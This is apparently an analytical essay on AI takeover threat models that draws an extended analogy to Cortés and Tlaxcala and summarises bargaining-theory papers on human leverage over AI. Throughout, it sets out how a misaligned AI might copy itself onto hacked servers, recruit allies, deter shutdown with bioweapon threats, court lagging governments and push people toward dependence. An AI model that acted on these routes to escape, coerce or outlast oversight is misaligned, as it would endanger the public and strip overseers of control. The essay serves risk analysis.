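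Running only a few copies might not help either. Karnofsky argues that one AI could hack into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruit a few human allies and earn the money to rent more computers. He borrows Shulman's description of such a world, with its plentiful unused computing power, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

If these replies are right, an AI would still need human allies, but perhaps only a few dozen to sign leases and accept deliveries, where Cortés needed tens of thousands to fight. It could look for them anywhere in the world and replace those who refused, so most would have little leverage. But any who knew enough could report the AI, and the authorities could then shut down its hidden servers.

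Shulman relies more on deterrence. An AI able to make biological weapons could threaten to use them if anyone attacked its data centres. Threats against the AI might work less well, because it may not mind losing individual copies. Shulman thinks training is unlikely to give an AI the goal of preserving any one copy, since developers constantly start and stop copies during training. Cortés could hardly have been so indifferent to losing 860 Spaniards. An AI might even accept a war that destroyed nearly everything if a few copies survived with machines able to rebuild industry. Shulman calls the need for such machines an extreme technological demand, since making chips alone requires huge supply chains. Until they exist, an attack on the data centres and chip factories could cripple even an AI that didn't mind losing copies.

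## The view that rival human groups would bring AI in

Steckler hopes that people would refuse to help a dangerous AI, and Shulman expects an AI to need fewer and fewer people. Others argue that a state or faction might accept an AI's help because it feared its human rivals more than it feared the AI. Tlaxcala joined Cortés because the Aztecs were already its enemy, and he took their capital with the army he gained. An AI with such allies would take over through them, so needing them would do little to restrain it.

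### How a small force grows

In a short talk from June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Conquerors do this by beating their rivals in battle and by offering a better Schelling point than those rivals do. A Schelling point is a choice people make because each expects the others to make it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, for example, may both go to the clock. A Mexican town that expected its neighbours to join Cortés had good reason to join him, whatever it thought of him, because otherwise it would have to face them all. Each victory brought Cortés allies for the next battle, and a rival could join him without a fight, so he did not have to beat everyone at once.

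The first advantage can therefore be quite small. Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, so Cortés's men mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo would have guessed from a list of their equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about ten thousand times larger.

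A commenter on the talk explained the gap by comparing conquest to an epidemic. A disease can spread through a whole population if each infected person infects slightly more than one other, but it dies out if each infects slightly fewer than one. Once it is spreading, the number of people it reaches depends more on the size of the population than on exactly how infectious it is. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a better model than multiplying a small army's size by its advantages.

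A force of 500 soldiers that came out of each victory 50 per cent stronger, counting both its losses and its new allies, would have the strength of about 97,000 soldiers after 13 victories. If it came out of each victory 5 per cent weaker, it would end with the strength of fewer than 260. But even with a 90 per cent chance of winning each battle, it would have only about a one in four chance of winning all 13.

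So one would expect many failures for each success. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way. But he does not think he chose only the lucky cases. As he pointed out in the earlier essay, the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and the Spaniards conquered both.

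An AI's first advantage might be as ordinary as a better gunsight. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit, so a soldier can hold it round a corner and wave it at the enemy. A faction with such weapons would win more fights, and undecided groups would begin to see it as the likely winner.

### Where the allies came from

Several readers doubted that victories bring allies. One thought a newly conquered region uses up more of its conqueror's resources than it supplies for about a generation, because he has to leave soldiers there and can recruit few of the people he has just beaten. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés sent his largely indigenous army against neighbouring peoples as soon as the Aztec war ended. Albuquerque used local forces to police and garrison the ports he took. The East India Company grew in a similar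 way. Before the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the commander of Bengal's army secretly agreed to change sides, and within a decade of the battle the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for more sepoys.

A more serious objection is that the conquerors' local support came from quarrels older than the conquest. One commenter quoted Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which describes many mutually hostile peoples, each looking for allies against the others. Another reader concluded that winning one region may not help with the next. A newcomer finds local support wherever there is already a quarrel to join, but needs a new quarrel in each region.

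Restall's own examples show that invaders could not always find rival groups to exploit. When Pedro de Alvarado invaded the Guatemalan highlands in 1524, the two main Maya powers there, the Cakchiquel and the Quiche, were already rivals, and the Spaniards used them against each other for the rest of the decade. In Yucatan, the Montejo family looked for a similar division but found none. They had only unreliable alliances with small dynasties, and the Spaniards never controlled the whole peninsula.

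But allies from earlier conquests also travelled to later ones. *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), a post on the blog Far Outliers, reproduces a passage from the same book about warriors from Huejotzinco, a neighbour of Tlaxcala, who served in campaigns from Michoacán to Guatemala. When the Spaniards came to accept the submission of the Maya town of Calkini in 1541, warriors from central Mexico arrived ahead of them and collected the tribute. Alvarado brought thousands of such warriors to Guatemala. Victory in Mexico therefore supplied the armies for later wars, but their success depended a good deal on the quarrels they found when they arrived. An AI would hardly have to search for quarrels between states, so the objection weakens the analogy less than it weakens the idea that conquest grows by itself.

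Local rulers also kept much of their power. At first the Spaniards did not speak the local languages, so they governed through existing nobles and took over the tribute and labour duties those nobles already collected. One reader thought such loose control would bring in little more than it cost. Kokotajlo answered that if ruling territory usually lost money, no city could have built an empire. The reader then asked why nobody had conquered the whole world, and the reply was that nobody has ever owned all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Larger empires have slower communications and more languages, and their people have less reason to stay united once their enemies are weak and far away. Another commenter estimated that premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million but split within a generation.

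Distance and language would be minor obstacles for an AI whose copies can communicate across the world in seconds, though the copies might still disagree. Whether local rulers stay in office may matter more to anyone trying to resist, because people might not notice that an AI had taken control if it governed through existing presidents and ministries.

### Why Tlaxcala fought first and joined later

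Kokotajlo was puzzled that the Spaniards had divided the locals, rather than the locals dividing the Spaniards, since the Spaniards also fought among themselves. Part of the answer may be that Tlaxcala was also exploiting Cortés, with some success until the Aztecs were beaten.

Tlaxcala was a confederation of four small states, each with its own ruler. The Aztecs never conquered it, but their allies surrounded it almost completely, according to Noticonquista (2019), a history project at Mexico's national university. *La República de Los Indios*, a student thesis by Ocon based largely on earlier historians, describes a war two years before the Spaniards came. The city of Cholula broke away from Tlaxcala with Aztec help, and a blockade cut off salt and starved many people. Ocon takes this episode from Restall but calls Restall's methods questionable, so the details are uncertain.

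In August 1519 four Totonac envoys brought Tlaxcala's council an offer of alliance from Cortés. The Totonacs paid tribute to the Aztecs, so the envoys might have been spies. Maxixcatzin, one of the four rulers, wanted to accept. Another ruler, Xicotencatl, and his son of the same name wanted to attack, because the strangers might be working for the Aztecs or become a new rival. After a third ruler intervened, the council decided to offer friendship and attack anyway. If Tlaxcala won, it would be rid of the strangers. If it lost, it could blame the fighting on other groups in the region and accept the alliance.

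Fighting the Spaniards showed the Tlaxcaltecs that the strangers were hard to destroy, which made them dangerous enemies and valuable allies. This can explain the alliance without supposing that the Tlaxcaltecs mistook the Spaniards for gods or gave in after an easy defeat. Contreras Martínez, in *La confrontación tlaxcalteca ante la Conquista*, objects that neither of those explanations fits a military society that had held off the Aztecs for so long.

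Vázquez Morales (2020) thinks in *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca* that the real alliance began only in the summer of 1520, after Cortés had come back beaten from Tenochtitlan and each side knew what it could get from the other. The new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, offered Tlaxcala peace, along with the salt, cloth and gold it had gone without. According to Ocon, he also offered a quarter of the Aztecs' territory. The younger Xicotencatl wanted to accept. Maxixcatzin said that the Aztecs would turn on Tlaxcala as soon as the Spaniards were dead, and pushed Xicotencatl down a flight of steps.

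Cortés promised Tlaxcala a share of everything they conquered together, including Cholula, Huejotzinco and Tepeaca. He wanted to march on the capital, but the Tlaxcaltecs persuaded him to take the Aztecs' subject provinces first. They argued that this would leave the capital without help, like cutting the roots of a tree, and would protect Tlaxcala from attack while its army was away.

Tlaxcala's own accounts need some caution. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that in later decades its leaders told the Spanish king they had always been loyal, because they wanted privileges from him. An illustration made for that purpose shows the locals giving Cortés turkeys on his arrival. Other sources describe fighting, and a map by the Otomis, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, shows Spaniards on horseback beheading people. A speech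 in which Maxixcatzin stands by the Spaniards at their weakest also suited the story of loyalty. The motives in these accounts are still believable, because Tlaxcala had a blockade to break and lost territory to recover.

### Why it did not expect to be next

Maxixcatzin did not trust the Aztecs to keep a bargain once they had nobody else to fear. He could have raised the same doubt about Cortés, who would have even less reason to keep his promises once the Aztecs were gone.

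Carballo argues that the two sides understood alliance differently. In central Mexico, a victorious city demanded taxes and recognition of its dominance, but did not try to run its subjects' politics, religion or economy. Spain was beginning to build an empire that did try to run them. The Tlaxcaltecs could therefore expect that, at worst, the alliance would leave them with the kind of overlord they already knew.

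Cortés also looked like the weaker partner. The historian Federico Navarrete (Noticonquista, 2021) finds it impossible to believe that he really commanded the rulers of Tlaxcala, Texcoco or Chalco, whose peoples were much richer and more powerful than his own contingent. Navarrete describes the coalition as a galaxy of armies, each with its own commanders and aims. Its members could see how many Spaniards Cortés had with him but could not know how many more would arrive later.

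The Tlaxcaltecs did not think of themselves and the Aztecs as one people facing an invader. Restall makes the same point about the Mayas of Calkini, who saw warriors from central Mexico as no less foreign than the Spaniards. "Indian" was a Spanish category, and Carballo rejects the old charge that Tlaxcala betrayed its own people.

In the October 2026 interview with Sheppard, Patel compared AI to an alien force whose motives the defenders barely understand. Tlaxcala fought beside the Spaniards for nearly two years and still misjudged what they would do after winning. A government that dealt with an AI running on a few thousand chips could make a similar mistake. The AI would seem weak and dependent on its host, and the government might not foresee how many copies of itself the AI could run later. Unlike Tlaxcala, governments today can read about what happened to Tlaxcala. They also have a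 word for humanity as a whole, but they still arm against one another.

### Technology for states that have fallen behind

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman described how an AI might find such allies. Suppose the United States and its friends lead in AI, and a misaligned system has escaped their control. It approaches governments that are behind, such as North Korea, or perhaps Russia or China. These governments would provide buildings and workers to construct robots and server farms that the AI would control, and the AI would give them the technology to catch up. Shulman thinks the knowledge such a system embodies might be worth as much as the planet. Neither side could easily trust the other, so the AI might begin by handing over something whose value the government could check immediately.

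Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even Russia or China would refuse. The AI might still get a government's help by posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers, but then the government would not know it was bargaining with an AI.

Shulman replied that the AI would have many arguments. It could say that it had never agreed to serve the officials in charge when it was made, that it had no particular wish to harm anyone, and that it could easily treat its partners well afterwards. It could also threaten a leader who refused, or the whole country. Above all, it could point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

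Patel then gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing conservative and racist politicians that he was on their side. As president, Johnson did more for liberalism than anyone since Franklin Roosevelt. The example shows how long a capable politician can deceive shrewd people, but Patel's objection was about governments that would know whom they were helping, and Johnson's backers did not.

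The argument about rivals can be made more exact with some invented numbers. Imagine two states that are both behind, and let the figures show how good each outcome is for the first of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | The rival refuses | The rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The state refuses** | 60 | 20 |
| **The state accepts** | 50 | 30 |

If the rival refuses, the state should refuse too, because an alliance with a misaligned AI is dangerous and the state has no need to take the risk. If the rival accepts, the state should accept too, because it would otherwise face both the AI and a much stronger neighbour. With these figures, it should accept if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to accept. Both states would be better off if both refused, but each might accept because it suspects the other will.

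Patel's objection and Shulman's reply are therefore compatible. A sensible government would refuse if it were sure the others would too, but might accept if it were not. An AI would naturally try to make the danger it posed seem small. If the danger seemed small enough that accepting alone was worth 70 instead of 50, the government would do better to accept whether or not its rival did.

The AI also needs only one government to say yes. If it approached 20, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 64 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since the first government to hear the offer could warn the rest. The governments with the least to lose may also be the least useful allies. North Korea, for example, has few advanced chips and little industry, and its enemies might bomb a large data centre there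 if they learned what it was for. China could help an AI far more, but it has less need of a deal because it is already close to the lead in AI.

### Rivalry and common rules in late 2026

No government is known to have received such an offer, so the evidence from 2026 is about a milder question, how much risk governments will take to keep up with each other. Reuters reported in November that President Trump did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Under that condition, how cautious one country can be depends on how cautious it believes the other is, as in the table. Armed forces are adopting AI quickly, which suggests that many officials think the same way.

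There are also attempts to agree on common rules. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Disclosure and checks would matter most for deals with a misaligned AI, because they would give each state some evidence of what the others were doing, and a promise alone would not reassure states that were already suspicious. North Korea is not in the G20, and in early December the compact was still only a proposal.

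Cuitláhuac also tried to form a common front when he sent an embassy to Tlaxcala in 1520. According to Vázquez Morales, he asked the peoples of the region to forget old injuries and defend their country together against the white men. The appeal failed because Tlaxcala did not believe the peace would outlast the danger, and Cuitláhuac could not guarantee that it would. The major powers are in a somewhat better position. They have time to set up inspections before any AI is able to bargain, and Shulman thinks it is obviously in all their interests that AI not overthrow every human government. But he made the point while explaining how distrust could lead them to build robot armies anyway.

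### Using an AI and bargaining with one

Trump's condition is about AI that the United States expects to control. If a government's AI does what it is told, the government has gained a powerful tool rather than an ally. It might use that tool to conquer its neighbours or oppress its own people, but the winners would be human. A government using AI this way would be more like a Spanish king equipping an army than like Tlaxcala joining Cortés.

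A government that knowingly bargains with a misaligned AI is in the position Tlaxcala was in with Cortés: its partner has aims of its own, and it has to guess what that partner will do after their common enemy is beaten. The race between states to build better AI is only weak evidence that any government would make such a bargain. Wanting better AI than China has is very different from being willing to give a hostile system its own factories, although a government that was losing a war might come to see handing over factories as the only way to get better AI.

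The evidence of rivalry matters more when a government wrongly believes its AI is obedient. The government adopts the system to keep up, cuts testing short because its rivals may be doing the same, and follows the AI's advice because the advice works. In Kokotajlo's scenario, advisers end up as rulers, and in Shulman's, an army one day stops obeying. Neither requires anyone to knowingly make a bargain with an AI, so Patel's question about who would be foolish enough to accept one does not apply.

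People might then hope to turn the AI systems against one another, as the peoples of Mexico failed to do with the Spaniards. If two rival states relied on AI systems with different aims, each state might use its own system to expose the other's. Kokotajlo doubts this would work. The Spaniards arrested, robbed and fought one another throughout the conquests and still won, and he expects AI systems to be good at cooperating even while they compete. The plan would be more likely to work if at least one of the systems were really obedient, because its owners could then trust its reports about the others.

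A government that discovered the truth in the middle of a war would still face a hard choice, because giving up the AI would weaken it against its enemy. Tlaxcala's council faced a similar choice in 1520, when the Spaniards were wounded, few and within its reach. It kept them as allies because it feared the Aztecs more.

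## How being needed gives an ally leverage

In the summer of 1520, Tlaxcala could choose between Cortés and an Aztec offer of peace, while Cortés had nowhere else to go, which helps explain why he promised Tlaxcala so much. In bargaining theory, a side's disagreement point is what it is left with if bargaining fails. A side with a good disagreement point can hold out for better terms from a side with a bad one, which has to take more or less what it is offered.

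### How the alternatives set the split

Suppose an AI and a group of workers can make 100 units of goods a year together, but each side can make only 10 alone. The workers also made 10 before the AI existed. Working together gains them 80 units, so if they divide the gain equally, each side gets its own 10 plus 40. The mathematician John Nash proposed a general rule in 1950 that gives the same result. Under his rule, the two sides choose the split that makes the product of their gains as large as possible.

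Now suppose the AI acquires robots and can make more by itself:

| AI makes alone | Workers have without a deal | Gain from a deal | AI gets | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |

The workers do the same job in the second row as in the first, but they get less than half as much because the AI would lose less if they walked out. In the last row, the AI would buy up the land and electricity the workers use if there were no deal, leaving them with nothing, so they accept 5 units, half of what they had before the AI existed. Both sides prefer this peaceful agreement to none, but the workers would have been better off if the AI had never been built.

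The ability to fight affects the split in a similar way. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes two states dividing a territory. If one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, fighting is worth 48 per cent of the territory to it (60 per cent of 80 per cent), and it will accept any offer above that. The other state does better by offering just over 48 per cent than by fighting, because it keeps what the war would have destroyed.

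### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) applies this reasoning to humanity and AI as a whole. It examines when people would be better off than they were before AI, even if the AI did not care about them.

In the model, people get a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest, which it uses to produce whatever it wants. It is fully productive only if people get at least *x̄*, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level. θ measures how independent the AI is, from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where they add nothing.

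People do not need all the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, because AI makes the resources they keep more productive. Mohseni's formula for human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people held everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when *sx* = 1, so the share they need, which Mohseni calls *x_h*, is 1/*s*. If AI makes human resources five times as productive, *x_h* is 0.2.

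If there is no deal, the AI keeps all the resources but produces only θ of its full output. With a deal it is fully productive but has only 1 − *x* of the resources. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than *x_h*, and they can do their part only if *x* is at least *x̄*. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*),

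where max means the larger of the two numbers.

If *x_h* = 0.2 and *x̄* = 0.05, then at θ = 0.5 any share between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off. At θ = 0.7 the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.3, and at θ = 0.8 it disappears. The AI could then make 80 per cent of its full output alone, which is what it would make after giving people the fifth of the resources they need. Human work would still add to its output, but by no more than the AI would give up to get it. Some economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because there will be too little AI to do all the work. Mohseni replies that this shows only that θ is below 1. To keep those jobs, people also need their work to be worth more to the AI than the resources they live on.

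The condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability. If an AI becomes a thousand times as productive both with people and without them, their help still increases its output by the same fraction. A brilliant AI that cannot make its own chips might therefore have to offer people better terms than a mediocre one that can.

### Leverage from the power to do harm

So far the AI has lost nothing but human help if bargaining fails. People might also be able to damage it, for instance by cutting the power to its data centres. Mohseni calls this cost γ and measures it as a fraction of the AI's full output. The most the AI would leave people then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ:

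| AI's independence (θ) | Limit on people's share if γ = 0 | Limit if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

People need more than 0.2, so with a γ of 0.1 they keep their leverage until θ reaches 0.9 instead of 0.8. If the AI were fully independent, they would need the ability to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

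Once θ has passed 0.8, the AI would be better off if people did not exist, and it keeps to the deal only because of the threat of sabotage. It would therefore have good reason to try to remove that threat, for example by guarding its power lines or moving its data centres. Capability also matters again here, because γ is the loss from sabotage as a fraction of what the AI can make. A loss of 10 units is a γ of 0.1 if the AI can make 100 units, but only 0.01 if it can make 1,000.

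### A possible deal is not always the deal people get

These limits show whether a good deal is possible, but the AI might push people well below them because it is more patient, acts faster or finds it easier to commit itself to a position. At the extreme, it would leave people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have without a deal if that is more. With the numbers above, people would need a welfare of 0.22 to keep working, about a third of what they had before AI. If they would lose half of their earlier welfare without a deal, the AI would have to leave them the other half. The AI could push people down to these levels even at θ = 0, when it needs them completely.

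Mohseni traces one path on which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm a breakdown would do to people all grow together. AI makes human resources three times as productive on this path, so a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67. But people fall below their old level once θ reaches about 0.34. Being needed may therefore stop protecting people long before the AI can do without them.

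The model does not show that AI will follow such a path. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, harder to hurt and stronger in bargaining, and that a breakdown will do people more harm. New tasks that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case θ might never get high enough to matter. The value of θ in 2026 depends on chips, power stations and robots, and cannot be calculated from the model.

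### Suppliers who compete

Treating humanity as a single party probably makes people look stronger than they are. Suppose two towns each own a power station that could supply an AI's data centre. The electricity is worth 100 to the AI, and each town would be left with 10 if it got no contract. If one town asks for 60, the other can win the contract by asking for 50, and they keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 10. Mohseni proves that this happens whenever any of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, however great the need. The towns could get more by selling their electricity jointly, if each could trust the other not to make a separate deal.

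Competition between AI systems would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, the full value of their help. Copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of competing, so a town approached by a thousand of them might have only one buyer for its help.

People who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, have much more leverage, but they may not use it to help everyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it. Everyone else becomes worse off at a much lower θ, unless the AI cares about them a good deal. The results differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. That seems plausible, since millions of people would find it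 harder to act together than a few chip companies would.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

People with leverage today might try to trade it for a promise of good treatment later. But an AI that is growing stronger may be unable to make such a promise believable, even if both sides would gain from it. In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon argued that there is usually a settlement that rational states would prefer to a costly war. They may still fight because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they cannot commit to the settlement. Powell showed that inability to commit can lead to war when there are large, rapid shifts in power.

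Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide in each of three years. If people fight now, they have a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, but the war destroys a fifth of it. Fighting is therefore worth 144 units to them (60 per cent of 240) and 96 to the AI. An even split would give each side 150, so both should prefer it. But by the second year the AI will be so strong that people would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning. It could then offer them just 8 units a year, and fighting would gain them no more than that. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they could expect only 116 in total. They therefore do better to fight at once, although both sides would prefer an even split if the AI were certain to honour it.

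In Mohseni's version, people can halt the development of more independent AI instead of going to war. They do so if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the present one, and both sides may lose as a result. A law or technical constraint that bound the AI to its promise would avoid the loss, but it would have to hold even if the AI later became able to outthink the people enforcing it. People would get better terms by settling the constraint while the AI still needed them. They also have to know how strong the AI is, which it may have reason to hide.

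Tlaxcala ran a similar risk when it chose between the Aztecs and Cortés, but it could keep its own army whichever side it chose. People who helped an AI become independent would be giving up the leverage that had made it bargain with them.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI no longer needs people and they can no longer hurt it, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal. In the example where people need a fifth of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.24 if the AI could use all the resources to produce 1 unit of what it wants, and at least 0.97 if it could produce 100. The required weight rises because an AI that can produce more with the resources gives up more by leaving some to people.

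The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare. The claim that the AI would eventually have to care about people almost perfectly also depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. An AI that wanted only a limited amount of something could leave people a comfortable share while caring about them much less.

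Copying adds a further difficulty, because some variants of a model may care less about people than others do. Suppose the caring variants leave 20 per cent of their resources to people and the others leave nothing. If variants that keep more also multiply faster, the uncaring ones will take over unless penalties take more than 20 per cent of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of them and confiscate 30 per cent of what they hold would take only 15 per cent on average. This again assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep. But developers choose which models to copy, and could favour the caring ones.

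### Does dependence make AI helpful?

A second paper from November 2026, Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examines whether an AI's dependence on people could itself lead to helpful behaviour. Their model works by natural selection, so the AI systems do not need to bargain or plan. Each running copy can either spend part of its resources on something useful to people or spend everything on multiplying. Because related copies share software and infrastructure, a failure occasionally hits all of them at once, and people repair some of them.

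If people repair helpful and selfish copies alike, the selfish ones outcompete the helpful ones, because they get the same repairs without the effort of helping. The whole population can therefore depend on people and still evolve to do nothing for them. Helping benefits a copy only if people prefer to repair the copies that have helped them, because it then makes the copy more likely to be repaired when it breaks.

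Suppose such a failure happens in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people always recognise the helpful copies and the AI cannot repair itself at all, selection favours copies that help 20 per cent of the time (2 divided by 10). If people judge correctly which copies are helpful less than about 86 per cent of the time, selection favours copies that never help. The same happens, however well people judge, once the AI can do about 20 per cent as much repair work as people can.

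Rewards given between failures can be much more effective. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, an extra reward worth an eighth of a copy's normal output is enough to make it worthwhile for the copy to always help. But people would have to keep giving the reward, which they can do only while they control resources that the AI wants.

Making more copies can weaken the incentive even if the AI's technology stays the same. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, four times as many copies get a quarter as much each. An AI whose own repair capacity was 5 per cent of people's would then reach the 20 per cent limit. This problem would not arise if one software patch could repair every copy at once, but it would if there were too few technicians to replace burnt-out chips.

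People may also stop checking which copies are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people over human generations. That seems a poor guide to the next decade, when governments and companies can pay inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions and that its thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

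They also find that an AI unable to repair itself could not drive the human population to zero. With fewer people to make repairs, failures would shrink the AI population until it did people less harm. This protects people, but only weakly, because they could survive in much worse conditions than before.

### When people cannot do without the AI

People's leverage also depends on how well they could manage without the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may have the legal authority and technical means to switch an AI off and still find it very hard to do so. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the system, a shutdown would hurt the people who ordered it. Over time they might also lose the knowledge to run these services themselves.

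Suppose that if people switched an AI off, it would lose 10 units and they would lose 30. They would do so only to prevent a loss of more than 30, so the AI could take up to 30 units from them without being switched off. If backup systems cut people's loss from a shutdown to 5, they could credibly threaten one over any loss greater than 5. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, rehearsals of the switch to them, and staff who keep their old skills. These measures would leave people better off if they and the AI failed to reach a deal, and would require no change to the AI.

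### Would an AI that does not need people harm them?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objects that losing leverage may be less dangerous than it sounds. As people become less important to the economy, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less to gain from it. Few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who do not stand in their way, but they would have one if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

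People harm wild animals that pose no threat to them, for example by clearing forests. Barnett thinks humans would fare better than the animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and because they might use technology to enhance their abilities. AI systems might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, since each could one day be weak compared with its successors. Barnett doubts that people would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, and hopes they would have something like a comfortable retirement.

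A commenter replied that an AI could extort people, for instance by threatening to release a pandemic unless they paid it. Both sides might prefer payment to the pandemic, but the AI could then demand more. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse, until the best offer they could get was a painless death.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's objection. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI could harm people without wanting to attack them. It might outbid them for land, energy and materials, all of which an AI with insatiable goals would want. No hostility was needed for the number of horses and mules in the United States to fall by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

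Barnett's case is therefore strongest for an AI with limited wants. Even then, Mohseni argues, people may want more than food and comfort. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them enough to accept correction, because each correction might keep it from getting something it wants. It would have to care more if their oversight worked better.

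## What allies did for conquerors and which of it AI could do

In Mohseni's model a single number, θ, stands for how much an AI could produce without people. In practice that means many separate jobs, and an AI might manage some of them years before others. Local people did at least eight kinds of work for the conquerors of Mexico, Peru and India:

| Function | Who did it then | What AI could do at the end of 2026 |
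|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Malintzin in Mexico | Nearly all of it |
| Guiding and spying | Totonac guides, Indian news-writers | Most of it, except where people keep secrets off computers and phones |
| Collecting tribute | Tax officials and landholders in Bengal | The accounts, but not the enforcement |
| Lending legitimacy | Manco Inca, the Mughal emperor | The words, from behind a human ruler |
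| Fighting | Tlaxcaltecs, Andean nobles, sepoys | Part of it, with weapons that people load and repair |
| Carrying | Totonac and Tlaxcaltec porters | Part of it, mainly on flat floors |
| Feeding the army | Maratha traders, Banjara carriers | Planning and ordering, but little of the physical work |
| Building and repair | Carpenters and diggers at Tlaxcala and Texcoco | Repetitive factory work, but few repairs |

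### Interpreting

When Cortés reached Mexico, none of his men spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and of Tlaxcala. In early 1519 he picked up Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya during eight years in Yucatan. A few weeks later the Maya of the Tabasco coast gave Cortés about twenty enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke Maya and Nahuatl. She translated Nahuatl into Maya and Aguilar translated Maya into Spanish, until she learned Spanish.

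Cortés could hardly check what his interpreter, Malintzin, told him. According to the Spanish accounts, a noblewoman of Cholula warned her in October 1519 that the city was about to attack, and Cortés had thousands of its people killed. Historians still disagree about whether anyone had planned an attack.

Cortés relied on Malintzin to interpret for him, but an AI would not need a human interpreter. Language models translate speech and writing between all the most widely used languages, and each copy can handle a different conversation. They are weaker in languages with few written texts to learn from, but few governments or large companies work only in those. People may come to depend on AI interpreters, and a general who uses one to talk to a foreign ally can check the translation no better than Cortés could.

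### Guiding and spying

The Totonacs advised Cortés to march through Tlaxcala because they knew it was the Aztecs' enemy. The lord of a town on the way recommended the road through Cholula, which was then allied with the Aztecs. If Cortés had taken that road, he might never have made the alliance with Tlaxcala that won the war. In India, the East India Company paid runners who carried letters and picked up news, and British envoys hired Indian writers to report on the courts of princes.

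An AI could do most of this with copies alone. It can find its way with maps and satellite images. Militaries already use AI to pick out targets. Shulman's point about smartphones applies to spying as well as policing. Copies could also read every message they managed to steal, which would take human spies far too long. But if a cabinet met in a room without phones or computers, the AI would need an informer there.

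### Collecting tribute

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Few of the Company's employees knew the languages or the tax records, so until 1772 it left the work in Bengal to Muhammad Reza Khan, an official of the old government. Under him, landholders collected the money from the peasants, often using their own armed men.

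Software can already calculate what each person owes, send the bills and take electronic payments. If somebody refuses to pay, it can freeze their bank account if the bank cooperates or the AI has broken into the bank's systems, but it cannot take a farmer's grain or evict a family. An AI might need tribute less than the Company did, since it could earn or steal money online. That money would be useful only while people were willing to sell the AI what it needed.

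### Lending legitimacy

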